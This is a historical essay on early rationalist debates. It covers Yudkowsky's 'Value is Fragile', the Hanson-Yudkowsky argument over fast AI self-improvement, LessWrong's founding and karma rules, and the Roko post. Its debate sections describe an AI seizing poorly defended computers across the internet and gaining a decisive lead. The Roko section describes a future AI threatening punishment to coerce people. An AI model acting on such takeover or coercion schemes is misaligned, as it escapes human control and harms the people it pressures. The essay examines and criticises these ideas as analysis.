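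He defended the word "fragile" by imagining minds that each lacked one human value. A mind with every value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or love, but did not care whether either was real, would settle for the feeling. A machine with no concern for conscious experience might keep making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether this was possible.

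Yudkowsky answered the objection that a superintelligence would get bored too by arguing that any efficient agent will explore for a while to find out which options are good, then mostly repeat the best one. He saw the human need for constant novelty as an extra that evolution happened to give us. In the comments, he guessed how likely other minds were to share some human traits. For evolved aliens, he rated the chance of pleasure and pain as high, something like human boredom as medium, and a sense of humour as low. For an AI that had improved itself out of its careless makers' control, his ratings were medium, low and low, in the same order.

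### What the conclusion still needs

If the steps are sound, they show that a machine could be extremely capable without caring about anything people care about. This result is valuable because the opposite assumption is so tempting, and Yudkowsky himself had once held it. But the argument needs several more premises to get from a machine that could be indifferent to us to a future with almost nothing of worth in it.

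One question is how far wrong the builders will go. The space of possible minds may be enormous, but builders aim for a small part of it, and their chance of hitting it depends on their methods. Modern language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and can describe human values in considerable detail. This makes it less plausible that human values are too complicated to get into a machine, although a machine that can describe a value does not necessarily act on it.

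The thought experiments also remove a value entirely, whereas an AI that cared slightly too little about novelty might produce only a slightly dull future. Small errors would be disastrous only if the machine pursued its goals so intensely that small differences in them had enormous effects, and *Value is Fragile* mostly assumes this.

The argument also assumes that nobody can correct the machine once it is running. In a later article, *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky limited the claim to an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans". The claim does not cover an AI that keeps consulting people and lets them change its goals. He had considered a version of this in December 2007, when a reader suggested that people could keep telling the machine what they want. He replied that spoken instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe if it did not already know what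 people wanted. This is a fair objection to relying on instructions alone, but it does not rule out a machine that accepts correction and learns from it.

Finally, the argument requires one set of goals to win. A commenter under *Value is Fragile* pointed out that a machine can pursue a single goal relentlessly only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. If many machines and people have to compete and bargain, no single error decides the outcome. Hanson commented there too, writing that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the grand conclusion. He and Yudkowsky had spent much of the previous November and December arguing about whether one machine could get that far ahead.

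### The debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky had first clashed over this in June 2008, when Yudkowsky complained that he was having to answer before he had written the essays his answer depended on. He wrote some of them in October, and on 12 November Hanson reopened the subject. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the posts, with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

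Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly about how it would arrive. Hanson expected engineers to copy a human brain into software, probably within two to six decades, before anyone programmed an intelligence directly, while Yudkowsky expected direct programming to succeed first. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1 percent, and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

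#### Hanson's case

Hanson started from the record of past growth, in which he saw long periods of steady growth interrupted by rare jumps to a faster rate. The jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Human economies doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He thought another jump would be substantially overdue within a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to a month.

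Hanson was also arguing for rapid change, since an economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. His disagreement was about who would share in the growth, because farming and industry had benefited large populations without giving any single farm or factory control of the world.

Yudkowsky replied that a trend is a poor guide once its causes change. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depends on how fast human engineers think. He would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster took over the work and progress did not speed up, though he would not say how much faster it would get. He also found it absurd to predict the same doubling time whether the next big invention was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ. Hanson answered that he had never said the rate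 would be the same in both cases. His figure was an estimate for someone who did not know which invention was coming, and he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at all at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson next asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that wants to develop a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep doing this in private until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson did not think a few more key insights would have saved it, because useful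 tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky argued that very little of what Engelbart's team produced improved its ability to invent. A better mouse may save an inventor some time, but it does not give the inventor a better brain. He thought this distinguished Engelbart's work from the human brain, which did let humans take over the world. The reply is reasonable, but it means Engelbart is not evidence for either side, because his case cannot show what happens when a team's inventions do make it much better at inventing.

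Hanson also listed about fifteen factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead will be larger if success depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry were much less one-sided, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that Engelbart had shared the mouse with fellow scientists, whereas AI projects with different values have much less reason to cooperate. He also said an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against its rivals.

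#### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as optimisation, by which he meant the power to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car, for example, would almost never produce something that can carry a passenger. Natural selection and human designers both produce such unlikely arrangements, but selection took millions of years to produce designs no more intricate than those a programmer can produce in an afternoon.

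He then distinguished the thing being improved from the process that improves it. Natural selection made cats and butterflies, but neither made natural selection work any better. A few products of evolution, such as sexual reproduction, did improve the process, and biologists organise the history of life around them. In human culture, likewise, each discovery helps with the next, but the brains that make the discoveries are much the same as those of the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could change this, because each improvement it made to itself would also make it better at making the next one.

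In the comments he compared this to a man pushing a wheelbarrow. If the man walks at a constant speed, the distance he covers grows linearly, but if his speed rises in proportion to that distance, the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected the curve for a self-improving AI to be either "flat" or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI was good enough to make useful changes to itself.

But improvements might also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors as human intelligence evolved, and the later steps do not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones. This is some evidence, but it comes from one lineage and from a process that never approached the limits of intelligence.

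Hanson complained that no one had set out the argument in the detail economists would expect, and he once wrote a summary of it because Yudkowsky had not supplied one. He did not see why AIs would build on their past successes more than teams of people with tools do. He also wanted to know exactly which innovations count as improving the improver. Economists already study which changes raise growth rates, using concepts that thousands of researchers have tested on other cases, while Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts. Yudkowsky's best reply was the one he had given about growth rates, that a method tested only on human economies may fail when the workers are not human.

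#### Where they part

A toy equation can make the disagreement more exact. It is only an illustration, and neither man used it. Let A be the ability of the leading AI project, and suppose that

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here k is a constant, and p measures how much present ability helps with the next improvement. In these examples, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. If p is one half, because improvements get harder to find, ability grows 36-fold in ten years. If p is 1, growth is exponential and ability rises about 22,000-fold over the same period. If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity after one year. A real machine's ability could not become infinite, but it could grow a great deal before physical limits stopped it.

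Now add a rival project with ability B, slightly behind, which improves in the same way and also copies from the leader at a rate s:

dB/dt = k × B^p + s × (A − B)

Write g for the leader's proportional growth rate, (dA/dt)/A. For a close rival, the percentage gap shrinks when

s > (p − 1) × g

If p is 1, the right-hand side is zero and any copying closes the gap, however fast the leader grows. This is close to Hanson's picture, in which the economy doubles every month and no one pulls far ahead of the rest. If p is 1.5 and g is 1 per year, the rival must copy at a rate above 0.5 per year to keep up. Since g rises when p is above 1, any fixed rate of copying eventually becomes too slow, which is close to Yudkowsky's picture. In 2008 nobody could measure p or s for an AI project, so both men had to argue from analogies.

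Hanson and Yudkowsky did not converge, though Hanson's own theory of disagreement implied that they should. Yudkowsky remarked that they saw the problem from such different angles that each found the other's error more obvious than the other's rationality. They debated again in person in 2011. In a 2014 post, quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hanson still accepted that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks. But he found it "implausibly extreme" that one project, using a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to taking over the world.

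By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that AI can help to improve AI, and it makes Engelbart a weaker precedent. It is still unclear whether p is above 1, since faster research could be the start of an acceleration or a gain that soon levels off. It is also unclear whether one project will pull far ahead of the rest. That depends partly on how much of their work the leading companies can keep rivals from seeing and copying. Both men also misjudged how AI would be built. Large companies train today's systems on enormous amounts of data instead of coding them by hand or copying a human brain.

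## The 2009 split and the launch of LessWrong

In November 2008, when he and Hanson both planned to write less, Yudkowsky presented readers with three options for Overcoming Bias. The editors could find seven authors who would each write weekly. They could open a community site where anyone could post, readers voted posts up or down, and editors moved the best ones to a front page. Or they could close the blog and leave the archive online, since Bostrom thought the blog should not be allowed to go into a slow decline.

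Yudkowsky preferred a mixture in which Overcoming Bias would carry fewer posts, as serious as before, and advertise for new authors. Alongside it, a community site would take readers' submissions and shorter, lighter pieces, including his own.

### What readers objected to

Most of the objections were to voting. Several readers named Digg, Reddit and Slashdot, large sites where users' votes decided what others saw, and said that votes there rewarded what the crowd already believed. One reader, Abigail, imagined a member entirely in favour of an open forum with voting, who thinks the cure for irrationality is to read the Bible and whose friends all vote for his posts.

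Some readers suggested alternatives. One, who had never seen an automatic system work, recommended MetaFilter, which relied on three or four human moderators and a public area for arguing about the site itself. Another liked the forum Something Awful, where people paid ten dollars to post and lost the money if the moderators banned them. The same reader thought users should vote on rules instead of posts, as users of the programmers' site Hacker News had done when they decided to ban stories about the American election.

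Other readers doubted that more writers as good as Yudkowsky and Hanson had been waiting for a forum. A reader called Roland answered that Overcoming Bias had only "the top guns". Someone who did not know what a prior was had nowhere to ask, and comments on the second or third page were effectively lost. A second site could in principle give Roland somewhere to learn and still leave the objectors something good to read, provided that it did not replace Overcoming Bias.

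### The plan and what came of it

On 27 January 2009, Yudkowsky announced a plan for a new site, tentatively named "Less Wrong", although somebody had already registered its web address on 10 December, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. Readers had voted on the name, but not all of them liked it. One took it to mean the posts would be less wrong than average but still wrong.

Under the plan, every new post would appear on LessWrong, and the chief editors would promote the ones they approved of to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page. Because Google ranked duplicate pages lower, a promoted post would move from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias along with its comments. Yudkowsky added that the editors might separate the two sites again if readers did not send in good posts. A commenter on the announcement who evidently had a say in the matter described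 a looser arrangement, in which Yudkowsky was developing a website and would tentatively use his position as an editor to promote some of its posts, for as long as their quality and relevance justified it.

A month later, in the Overcoming Bias post *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, Yudkowsky told readers that he, Hanson and Bostrom had revised "some of the plans" after further discussion. They were waiting to see whether the new site was stable and how voting and threads affected the tone of the comments. By early March, the home page of Overcoming Bias (2009) listed LessWrong's five latest posts in a sidebar, and LessWrong did the same for Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky warned readers not to expect regular summaries beyond that. LessWrong got its own front page, and its editors chose the posts for it.

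None of the three editors seems to have explained in public why they dropped the original plan. A quarrel is unlikely, since Hanson wrote two of LessWrong's first posts, "Test Your Rationality" and "The Costs of Rationality", and was one of its administrators. The guarded January comment suggests they dropped the plan because Overcoming Bias would have had to carry other people's posts on subjects its founder had not chosen. Hanson was also trying to spend less time on the blog, and a front page would have needed editors.

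The separation made more difference to LessWrong than to Overcoming Bias. Under the January plan, posts the editors approved would have appeared on an established blog. LessWrong's editors still picked out posts for casual readers, but on a new site that those readers first had to find.

### Software, hosting and sponsors

In November Yudkowsky had asked readers to recommend software and told them that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute would both pay for it if necessary. He wanted voting, better comment threads, a quick way to find new comments, and a way for readers to find out who lived near them. Several readers suggested Scoop, the program behind the political site Daily Kos. Another pointed out that Reddit had recently made its code public.

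The builders chose Reddit's code. Reddit was designed for sharing links, so they added an editor for writing and formatting essays. A software company, Trike Apps, hosted and maintained the site. The code was open to anyone, and the site's About page invited volunteers who could program in Python to work on it. LessWrong still has a record of the page's statement that the Oxford institute brought readers the site, and that neither the institute nor the university necessarily endorsed anything on it. This does not establish who paid. The institutes had offered money in November, but in the spring Yudkowsky was still asking for programmers who could spare a day or two, and he blamed the shortage of programmers for missing features.

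*Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features*, a thread for complaints, gives a good idea of how unfinished the site was. The search box sent people to Trike's test server. Authors left essays lying as drafts for hours in the belief that they had published them. The software also could not cope with a negative score. Users had karma, a running total of other people's votes on what they wrote, and the program apparently stored it as a 32-bit number with no minus sign. A user with −3 points therefore saw

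2^32 − 3 = 4,294,967,293

One user, who had received nothing but downvotes for suggesting a different name for karma, came back to find this score and thanked everybody.

Reddit's code supplied voting and threads, two of the four items on Yudkowsky's list, but was poor at the other two. Users complained that nested replies made new comments hard to find, and one asked for a map of members based on the locations in their profiles.

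Yudkowsky moved his old essays to the new site as what his own *Overcoming Bias* page calls "seed content", and had the old addresses redirect to the new ones. The comments were moved too, so some discussions on LessWrong predate the site. The test version opened without the essays. The transfer damaged some of them. Japanese characters appeared in a post about neurons, another post lost its author's name, and a third lost the spaces around its italics.

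The forwarding removed a large part of Overcoming Bias's archive from the site. Midas Oracle's *Are good blogs driven by author personalities or by well drilled topics* refers to an "Overcoming Bias purge" and notes that the economist Justin Wolfers's four posts remained on what had become Hanson's personal blog, while Yudkowsky's now led to LessWrong. "Purge" is a strong word, since Yudkowsky was taking his own work with him, but readers who went to Overcoming Bias for its debates would now find one side of them on another site.

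### When LessWrong opened

Sources date the launch of LessWrong to 1 February, late February or 5 March 2009. The first date is wrong, because in a post that GreaterWrong dates to 9 February, Yudkowsky wrote that the builders were still working on the site and might or might not finish that week. The 1 February date may have come from someone who knew only the month and had to fill in a day.

The other two dates refer to different events. On 26 February, the test version opened to the public. People could register and comment, but only administrators could post. An outside notice, Biostasis' *Less wrong*, sent readers to this version. On 5 March, Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Posting now enabled* that anyone with at least 20 karma could publish a post, and that he or Hanson could make exceptions. This made LessWrong the community site proposed in November. Scott Alexander evidently counted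 from about 5 March, since the EA Forum dates his essay on five years and one week of LessWrong to 13 March 2014.

Posting on LessWrong was open, and votes largely replaced the approval that authors had needed on Overcoming Bias. When asked what was on topic, Yudkowsky said he should be ready to lower his standards somewhat, because readers could downvote whatever annoyed them. He asked readers to demand more from a post the further it strayed from rationality, and to be especially wary of "rational" arguments for conclusions they already liked.

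In January a reader had doubted that the new format would change much, since hardly anyone but Hanson and Yudkowsky was submitting posts. The doubt was reasonable but wrong. *Progress Report* counted 113 articles, 100 of them since 5 March, and Yudkowsky concluded that having to go through an editor had put off far more people than he had realised. The report is dated 24 April, but a commenter described the original as a month old, so the rate was between two and five posts a day. The articles had 12,428 comments, or about 110 each, compared with about 16 per post in the first year of Overcoming Bias. Some of the difference is due to the software, because threads encouraged short replies and a bug gave people a point of karma just for commenting.

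The site had also found at least one new author, Alexander, of the kind that readers had thought did not exist. He wrote as Yvain, and Yudkowsky singled him out for "too many excellent posts to mention". But the worry about quality had some basis. One reader of *Progress Report* still preferred Overcoming Bias, because finding anything as good on LessWrong took a lot of sifting through mediocre posts.

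### The ban on talking about AI

LessWrong opened with a rule against discussing the subject its founder cared about most. In *And Say No More Of It*, the post of 9 February, Yudkowsky announced a two-month moratorium on Friendly AI, the intelligence explosion and everything else to do with the Singularity. The About page worded this as a request that users avoid mentioning the Singularity or artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can handle the full range of problems people can, until the end of April 2009. The aim was to prevent "topic drift" while the community was getting established.

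Yudkowsky's simplest reason was that he had already written too much about the Singularity. He had spent months on the subject because he had wanted to write about it for years, and he apologised to readers with no interest in it for having "polluted" their blog. He also wanted the site to attract a general audience, which might be put off if the first thing it found was a discussion of superintelligence. He also thought that some subjects, including AI, quantum mechanics and consciousness, drive people slightly crazy even when there is truth in them.

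Yudkowsky's main argument was that linking clear thinking to AI safety made people less keen to promote it, which he had seen happen. Someone handing out flyers for clear thinking ought to be keener if it also helps to make AI safe, since that is one more reason to hand them out. But creating a Friendly AI meant raising money, recruiting theorists, working out the theory and writing the program. Handing out flyers was so many steps removed from the AI that it seemed hardly worth the trouble to people who were thinking about that goal.

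He compared this with a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen. The lawyer could do more good by working that hour at the office and donating the pay, which might hire five people to serve. But the hour in the kitchen keeps the lawyer interested and makes a substantial donation more likely later. Friendly AI research offered outsiders nothing similar to do, but a rationality movement could offer many such activities, including writing to newspapers, holding events and starting a magazine, as long as the larger cause did not make these seem trivial.

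Yudkowsky wrote that one of his motives was to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. He thought this could work only if he cared about the community for its own sake and accepted that he would never recruit most of its members. A reader called Nominull objected that nobody can maximise two things at once, so any move towards the hidden goal must set back the open one. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that people are not perfect reasoners, and that pursuing a goal directly can be a poor way of reaching it.

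The reply is partly fair, since a site that turned every conversation to AI would drive away people who might have become interested in the subject later. But his evidence that the subject itself drained enthusiasm was mostly his own years of trying and failing to start a movement around the Singularity. He could equally have failed because most people found the case unconvincing.

One newcomer, who had arrived two months earlier for exactly the material the rule excluded, asked Yudkowsky to bring it back. Another reader thought the Singularity movement already had too much support. Yudkowsky replied that the versions of the idea that had caught on were mutant ones, and that the Singularity Institute might one day have to change its name.

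Users seem to have enforced the ban mainly by reminding one another of it. In a thread that asked for beliefs that most others on the site did not share, a user named Daniel listed his opinions on AI, including that the computer is a terrible metaphor for the brain and that simulating a whole brain will not succeed. Another user thanked him, pointed out that nobody was supposed to discuss such things until May, and asked for the thread to stop there, though the list stayed up. Someone else was surprised that LessWrong had a schedule at all and went back to the About page to find the rule.

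The limits of the ban were unclear. One user asked whether it covered Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when an almost perfect predictor has already predicted the choice. The user asked because the predictor in LessWrong's version is a superintelligence. Anna Salamon, who worked with the Singularity Institute, suggested a sister site on the same software for discussing AI. Others proposed labels that would let readers hide the subject. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named*, people jokingly called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and occasionally called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

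The ban on new discussion also did not cover the old essays being moved from Overcoming Bias, and anyone who read those in order would still reach the ones about superintelligence. The ban lapsed at the end of April, and people continued to argue for years about how much room AI should have on the site.

### Overcoming Bias without Yudkowsky

Overcoming Bias eventually became a one-man blog, but in the first week of March 2009 its home page still carried posts by people other than Hanson, and some of them kept closer to the original subject than he did. One described a 1973 experiment in which a planted speaker talked groups of school students out of their views on bussing children for racial integration, and the experimenters then asked the students whether their opinions had changed. Hanson wrote that week about President Obama's economic policy and why a pizza maker would list sugar as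 "evaporated cane juice".

In his longer posts, he was developing a theory of his own. He asked why investors prefer managed funds that do worse on average, why donors choose whom to support instead of offering prizes for success, and why companies ignore betting markets in favour of a decisive boss. He answered, as he had for teachers and doctors, that people want a connection with someone impressive. This mattered to him because the preference worked against most of the institutions he had designed, including betting markets. He called understanding it "the highest priority".

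Hanson then ran the blog alone for about three years, according to Overcoming Bias. In 2012 he wanted time to write a book, so he brought in Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman, who had been a guest in the AI debate, as co-bloggers. This arrangement was a smaller version of the November 2008 plan, with a few chosen authors sharing the work. It lasted until the following year, when Hanson decided his working habits had changed and went back to running the blog alone.

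## Karma, moderation and the rules of discussion

Votes on LessWrong affected how prominently the software displayed a post or comment. They also determined, through karma, what the author could do on the site.

### How karma worked

The managers of the site set out the rules on the old About page of LessWrong and revised it as the rules changed. The version that covers both posting areas must date from 2010 or later. Under that version

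karma = 10 × M + D + C

where M is the number of upvotes minus downvotes on a user's posts in Main, the area for finished essays. D is the same figure for posts in Discussion, the area for lighter or unfinished ones, and C is the figure for comments. Three rules depended on these scores:

- A user needed at least 20 points to post in Main and at least 2 to post in Discussion.
- A user could cast at most four times their karma in downvotes. Upvotes had no limit.
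- The software collapsed any comment that scored −3 or lower, so most readers had to click to see it.

LessWrong added its rules one at a time. In its first weeks, each comment automatically received an upvote from its own author, so anyone could qualify to post by writing 20 comments. One user with 19 points openly tried this, then tested whether the software would let them vote against their own comment, which it did.

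On 8 April 2009, *Zero-based karma coming through* (Yudkowsky, 2009) announced the end of self-voting. One of the site's programmers then capped each user's downvotes at their karma, so that nobody could open an account and vote everything down. Some regular users unexpectedly hit the limit, and the programmer raised it to four times their karma. One user pointed out that an attacker could still open several accounts and have them upvote one another. Nobody had done this yet, and the same user wondered whether they were all "just chasing ghosts".

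Votes on posts began to count ten times as much in December 2009. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, riceissa dates the announcement, "Karma Changes", to 22 December. One reader objected that a factor of two or three would have been enough, since posts already attracted more votes than comments, and that the managers should have discussed the change first. The programmer replied that he had only done what he was told, which started a long argument about the moral duties of programmers.

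### A newcomer's first weeks

Suppose a user named Ruth joins in 2011 with no karma. She can comment and upvote but cannot downvote. Three people upvote her first comment and one downvotes it. She now has 2 points, enough to post in Discussion and cast eight downvotes.

Over the next month, her comments bring her to 14 points. She then posts a question in Discussion, which gets nine upvotes and two downvotes. This brings her to 21 points, so she can now post in Main.

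Her first essay there gets two upvotes and five downvotes. The score of −3 loses her 30 points, which undoes a month's work and leaves her at −9. She defends the essay in a comment, which also falls to −3, and the software collapses it. She is now at −12 and can no longer post in either area. She needs a net 14 upvotes on her comments to post in Discussion again and a net 32 to post in Main.

Before Discussion existed, a user had compared this danger to dying in a video game without having saved. First posts often did badly, even when the author would later have written good ones, so the user wanted a higher threshold for posting, which would have given new authors enough karma to survive a failure. Others suggested ignoring votes on newcomers' comments for about the first two weeks, or letting authors mark a post so that votes on it would not affect their karma. The About page mentions neither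 option.

The Discussion area, which opened in 2010, dealt with part of the problem because a bad post there lost its author a tenth as much karma as a bad main post. In the replies to *We have a new discussion area*, one user called it "so much less intimidating" than writing a main post. Another already preferred it to Main, where people felt they had to write five paragraphs to make a one-paragraph point. People had previously put small questions in open threads, which were posts with no set topic. In *New discussion section on LessWrong*, one reader saw no good reason to keep those threads, while another still wanted "a proper forum".

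### What the editors could do

When choosing posts to promote to the front page, the editors looked for new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. In a 2009 comment on CannibalSmith's *Positivist's guide to voting*, a user pointed out that a post's score depended heavily on whether Yudkowsky promoted it, because other posts did not appear on the front page. Once votes on posts counted tenfold, a promotion that brought in ten extra upvotes gave the author 100 more karma points.

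Editors could also move a post from Main to Discussion. One author's post was in Main for about half a day, mostly with a score of around −4, before somebody moved it. Moderators could fix broken formatting, change a post's tags, and remove spam and off-topic posts. If a user kept making comments that others heavily downvoted, moderators could start deleting that user's new comments.

These powers were broad, and users disagreed about what justified them. In a dispute over deletions, one user asked how Yudkowsky could delete posts like a dictator if the blog belonged to its community. The user also wanted a public, consistent policy and an apology. Yudkowsky had explained his general view of moderation in 2009, but he did not publish a post on deletion policy until the end of 2012.

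### "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism"

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (21 April 2009), Yudkowsky argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, good conversation attracts a fool. If the fool is fairly articulate, the regulars feel obliged to reply, and soon much of the discussion is about the fool's mistakes. A second fool arrives, and the two start talking to each other. The members with the highest standards leave first because they tend to have the best alternatives, and their departure lowers the quality further. A moderator who waits for an undeniable offence will therefore act too late.

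Yudkowsky thought people from universities were especially slow to see this. They regard censorship as a grave sin, but high fees and professors' power over grades already protect their own discussions. He also blamed an instinct to stop anyone from becoming a chief, which he traced to hunter-gatherer bands. He usually supported moderators, even those he opposed in a community's internal politics, because in his experience they doubted themselves too much.

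On LessWrong, ordinary users could do much of the moderation by downvoting. Yudkowsky knew that some would hesitate to downvote a comment that seemed poor because they worried that they merely disagreed with it or disliked its author. He bet that the comment really was poor at least nine times out of ten, and told them to downvote it.

The figure is a guess, and the advice fits badly with the Sequences, in which Yudkowsky warned that people look harder for flaws in arguments whose conclusions they dislike. A reader who had learned that lesson had good reason to hesitate. His evidence was also one-sided. He had seen communities decline under timid moderators, but harm from heavy-handed ones is harder to notice, because the people they drive away are no longer there to complain. Yudkowsky advised anyone who disliked the person in charge to leave, as he had once done himself. If critics do leave,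 the leader hears less and less disagreement. Users who raised this objection against him in 2010 called the effect "evaporative cooling", a term from one of his own essays.

In *Discourse Norms*, a 2019 discussion, one contributor argued that moderators of a civic or public space must meet a higher standard. It was unclear whether LessWrong was such a space, because Yudkowsky in effect owned it but had invited its users to think of it as theirs.

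In practice, Yudkowsky seems to have tolerated a good deal of criticism. A long-time reader later pointed out that harsh comments from 2007 to 2009 remain under his posts, many with his replies. His argument was easier to apply to spam and fools than to a post by a respected contributor that he thought might hurt the people who read it.

### Habits of argument

The Sequences gave voters a shared idea of what to reward. One piece of advice was to avoid examples from party politics. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer", from February 2007, Yudkowsky criticised a standard puzzle in AI textbooks, in which a program has to decide whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist. Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are usually pacifists while Republicans usually are not. The puzzle is about conflicting rules, but Yudkowsky objected that a Republican student might feel insulted and stop thinking about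 the logic. He suggested that people who needed a political example use something like Louis XVI. Many users went further and avoided current politics altogether.

Another habit was to replace a disputed word with its meaning, which users called "tabooing" the word, after the party game. If two people argue about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest, each should try to state their view without the word "sound". One will say that the tree makes the air vibrate, and the other that nobody hears anything. They can then see that they agree about what happens. During an argument about how to run websites, one user proposed a permanent taboo on "virtual community".

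Users also tried to state how confident they were, to say openly when they had changed their minds, and to thank people who had corrected them. *Unstable karma* is a small example. Its author's karma had fallen from 38 to 20 in less than an hour, though the scores on their latest comments had hardly changed. They guessed that work on the site's design had upset the counter, and asked about it. They then added a note saying that the mystery was solved and thanking two users, Normal_Anomaly and nazgulnarsil. The score had fallen by 18 points, one at a time, and the author had written exactly 18 comments and posts, so they were now "about 99% confident" that somebody had voted down everything they had written. When the karma came back, they asked readers not to add sympathy votes.

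Rough arithmetic supports the figure. Suppose a software fault and a hostile voter seemed equally likely at first, and a fault was equally likely to remove any number of points from 1 to 38. A fault would then remove exactly 18 points one time in 38, while a person voting down everything would always remove 18. The odds are therefore 38 to 1 in favour of a hostile voter, a probability of about 97 percent. The points also fell one at a time, which makes a hostile voter slightly more likely still.

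The cap on downvotes did not prevent this kind of attack. A voter with only 5 karma points could cast 20 downvotes, more than enough to remove almost half the karma this author had earned. In July 2014 the moderators banned a user for mass-downvoting other users.

### The Roko case

On 23 July 2010, a contributor who wrote as Roko published a post that used ideas from timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky was developing. The theory implies that two people who understand each other's reasoning well enough can cooperate without communicating, because each knows that the other will choose the same way. Roko asked what would happen if one of the two was a superintelligence that did not exist yet.

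Roko argued, roughly, that a powerful and benevolent AI would want people to have built it sooner, since it could have prevented a great deal of suffering. It could not change the past, but people in 2010 could try to predict what it would do. If they expected it to punish those who had known about it and failed to help, some of them would work harder to create it. The AI might therefore have a reason to be the kind of machine that carries out the punishment. Such a threat can influence only people who have thought of it, so by the argument's logic Roko was endangering his readers. Rob Bensinger, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2015 that Roko had meant this as an argument against building such an AI.

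The argument has several weak points. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped. The threat could work only if people in 2010 could predict the AI's decisions well enough for its real intentions to affect what they did, and nobody can do that. An AI also gains nothing by making such threats if people ignore them. And one can equally imagine an AI that would punish people for helping.

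Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. The ban lasted until 2015. In August 2014 he explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He said he had been shocked that Roko would publish an idea that Roko himself believed endangered anyone who heard it, and had also worried that some other version of the argument might work. He admitted that he should have made his disbelief clear. His explanation is consistent with what he did, but in 2010 he had written of "a genuinely dangerous thought", so it was natural for readers to conclude that he took the threat seriously.

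There is little evidence that Roko's post caused harm at the time. The post mentioned someone who had had nightmares about the idea, and Roko later wished he had never come across such ideas. Some users said the post had hurt people, but there is no good evidence of a wider panic. Gwern, a well-known contributor, thought that only a few users took the idea very seriously, and that the people who described its victims in detail never seemed to know any of them personally.

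One serious case came much later. In 2025 *The New York Times* quoted the blog of Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group called the Zizians. LaSota had come to believe that continuing to try to save the world would lead to endless torture by a coalition of unfriendly AIs. This fear is related to Roko's claim but almost reverses it, because in Roko's version a friendly AI punishes people who do too little.

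The ban made the idea hard to discuss sensibly. People who thought it might be dangerous would not describe it, so they could not give their reasons, and one of them found it stressful to argue under these conditions. Another defended the deletion by arguing that either the post was false and did not deserve protection, or it was true and no informed person would want to read it. Critics rightly answered that false claims are often worth discussing, because people need to learn why they are false. The ban also covered objections to Roko's argument, so someone who heard a garbled version elsewhere could not learn on LessWrong what was wrong with it.

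Deleting a post also made people curious about it and gave opponents of censorship a reason to spread it. In *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours*, the user waitingforgodel promised a website that would republish posts as moderators deleted them. Seven weeks earlier, this user had threatened to raise existential risk by 0.0001 percent whenever Yudkowsky censored something. The plan was to send an email or make a phone call to draw attention to a certain law. Yudkowsky deleted a post anyway, and 20 minutes later waitingforgodel claimed to have carried out the threat.

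If the risk is extinction, an increase of 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, means about 6,900 expected deaths in a world of 6.9 billion people. It is hard to believe that one email could have this effect or that anyone could measure it. The protest resembled Roko's argument, since it tried to control a decision by threatening punishment. It failed because Yudkowsky ignored it, and ignoring the threat is also a good way to deal with Roko's AI. But the deletions prolonged the quarrel, and the case eventually reached the press and became one of the best-known facts about LessWrong.

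### The new rules of 2012

In the late summer of 2012, users discovered that they now lost 5 points of karma for replying to a comment with a score of −3 or lower. The penalty was meant to stop people from "feeding trolls" (encouraging troublemakers by answering them). Nobody seems to have announced it. People learned of it from a warning on the screen and worked out the details by experiment in a thread about a different problem, *Karma for last 30 days*. One user still had 464 points after replying further down a thread that began with a heavily downvoted comment, so the penalty applied only to direct replies.

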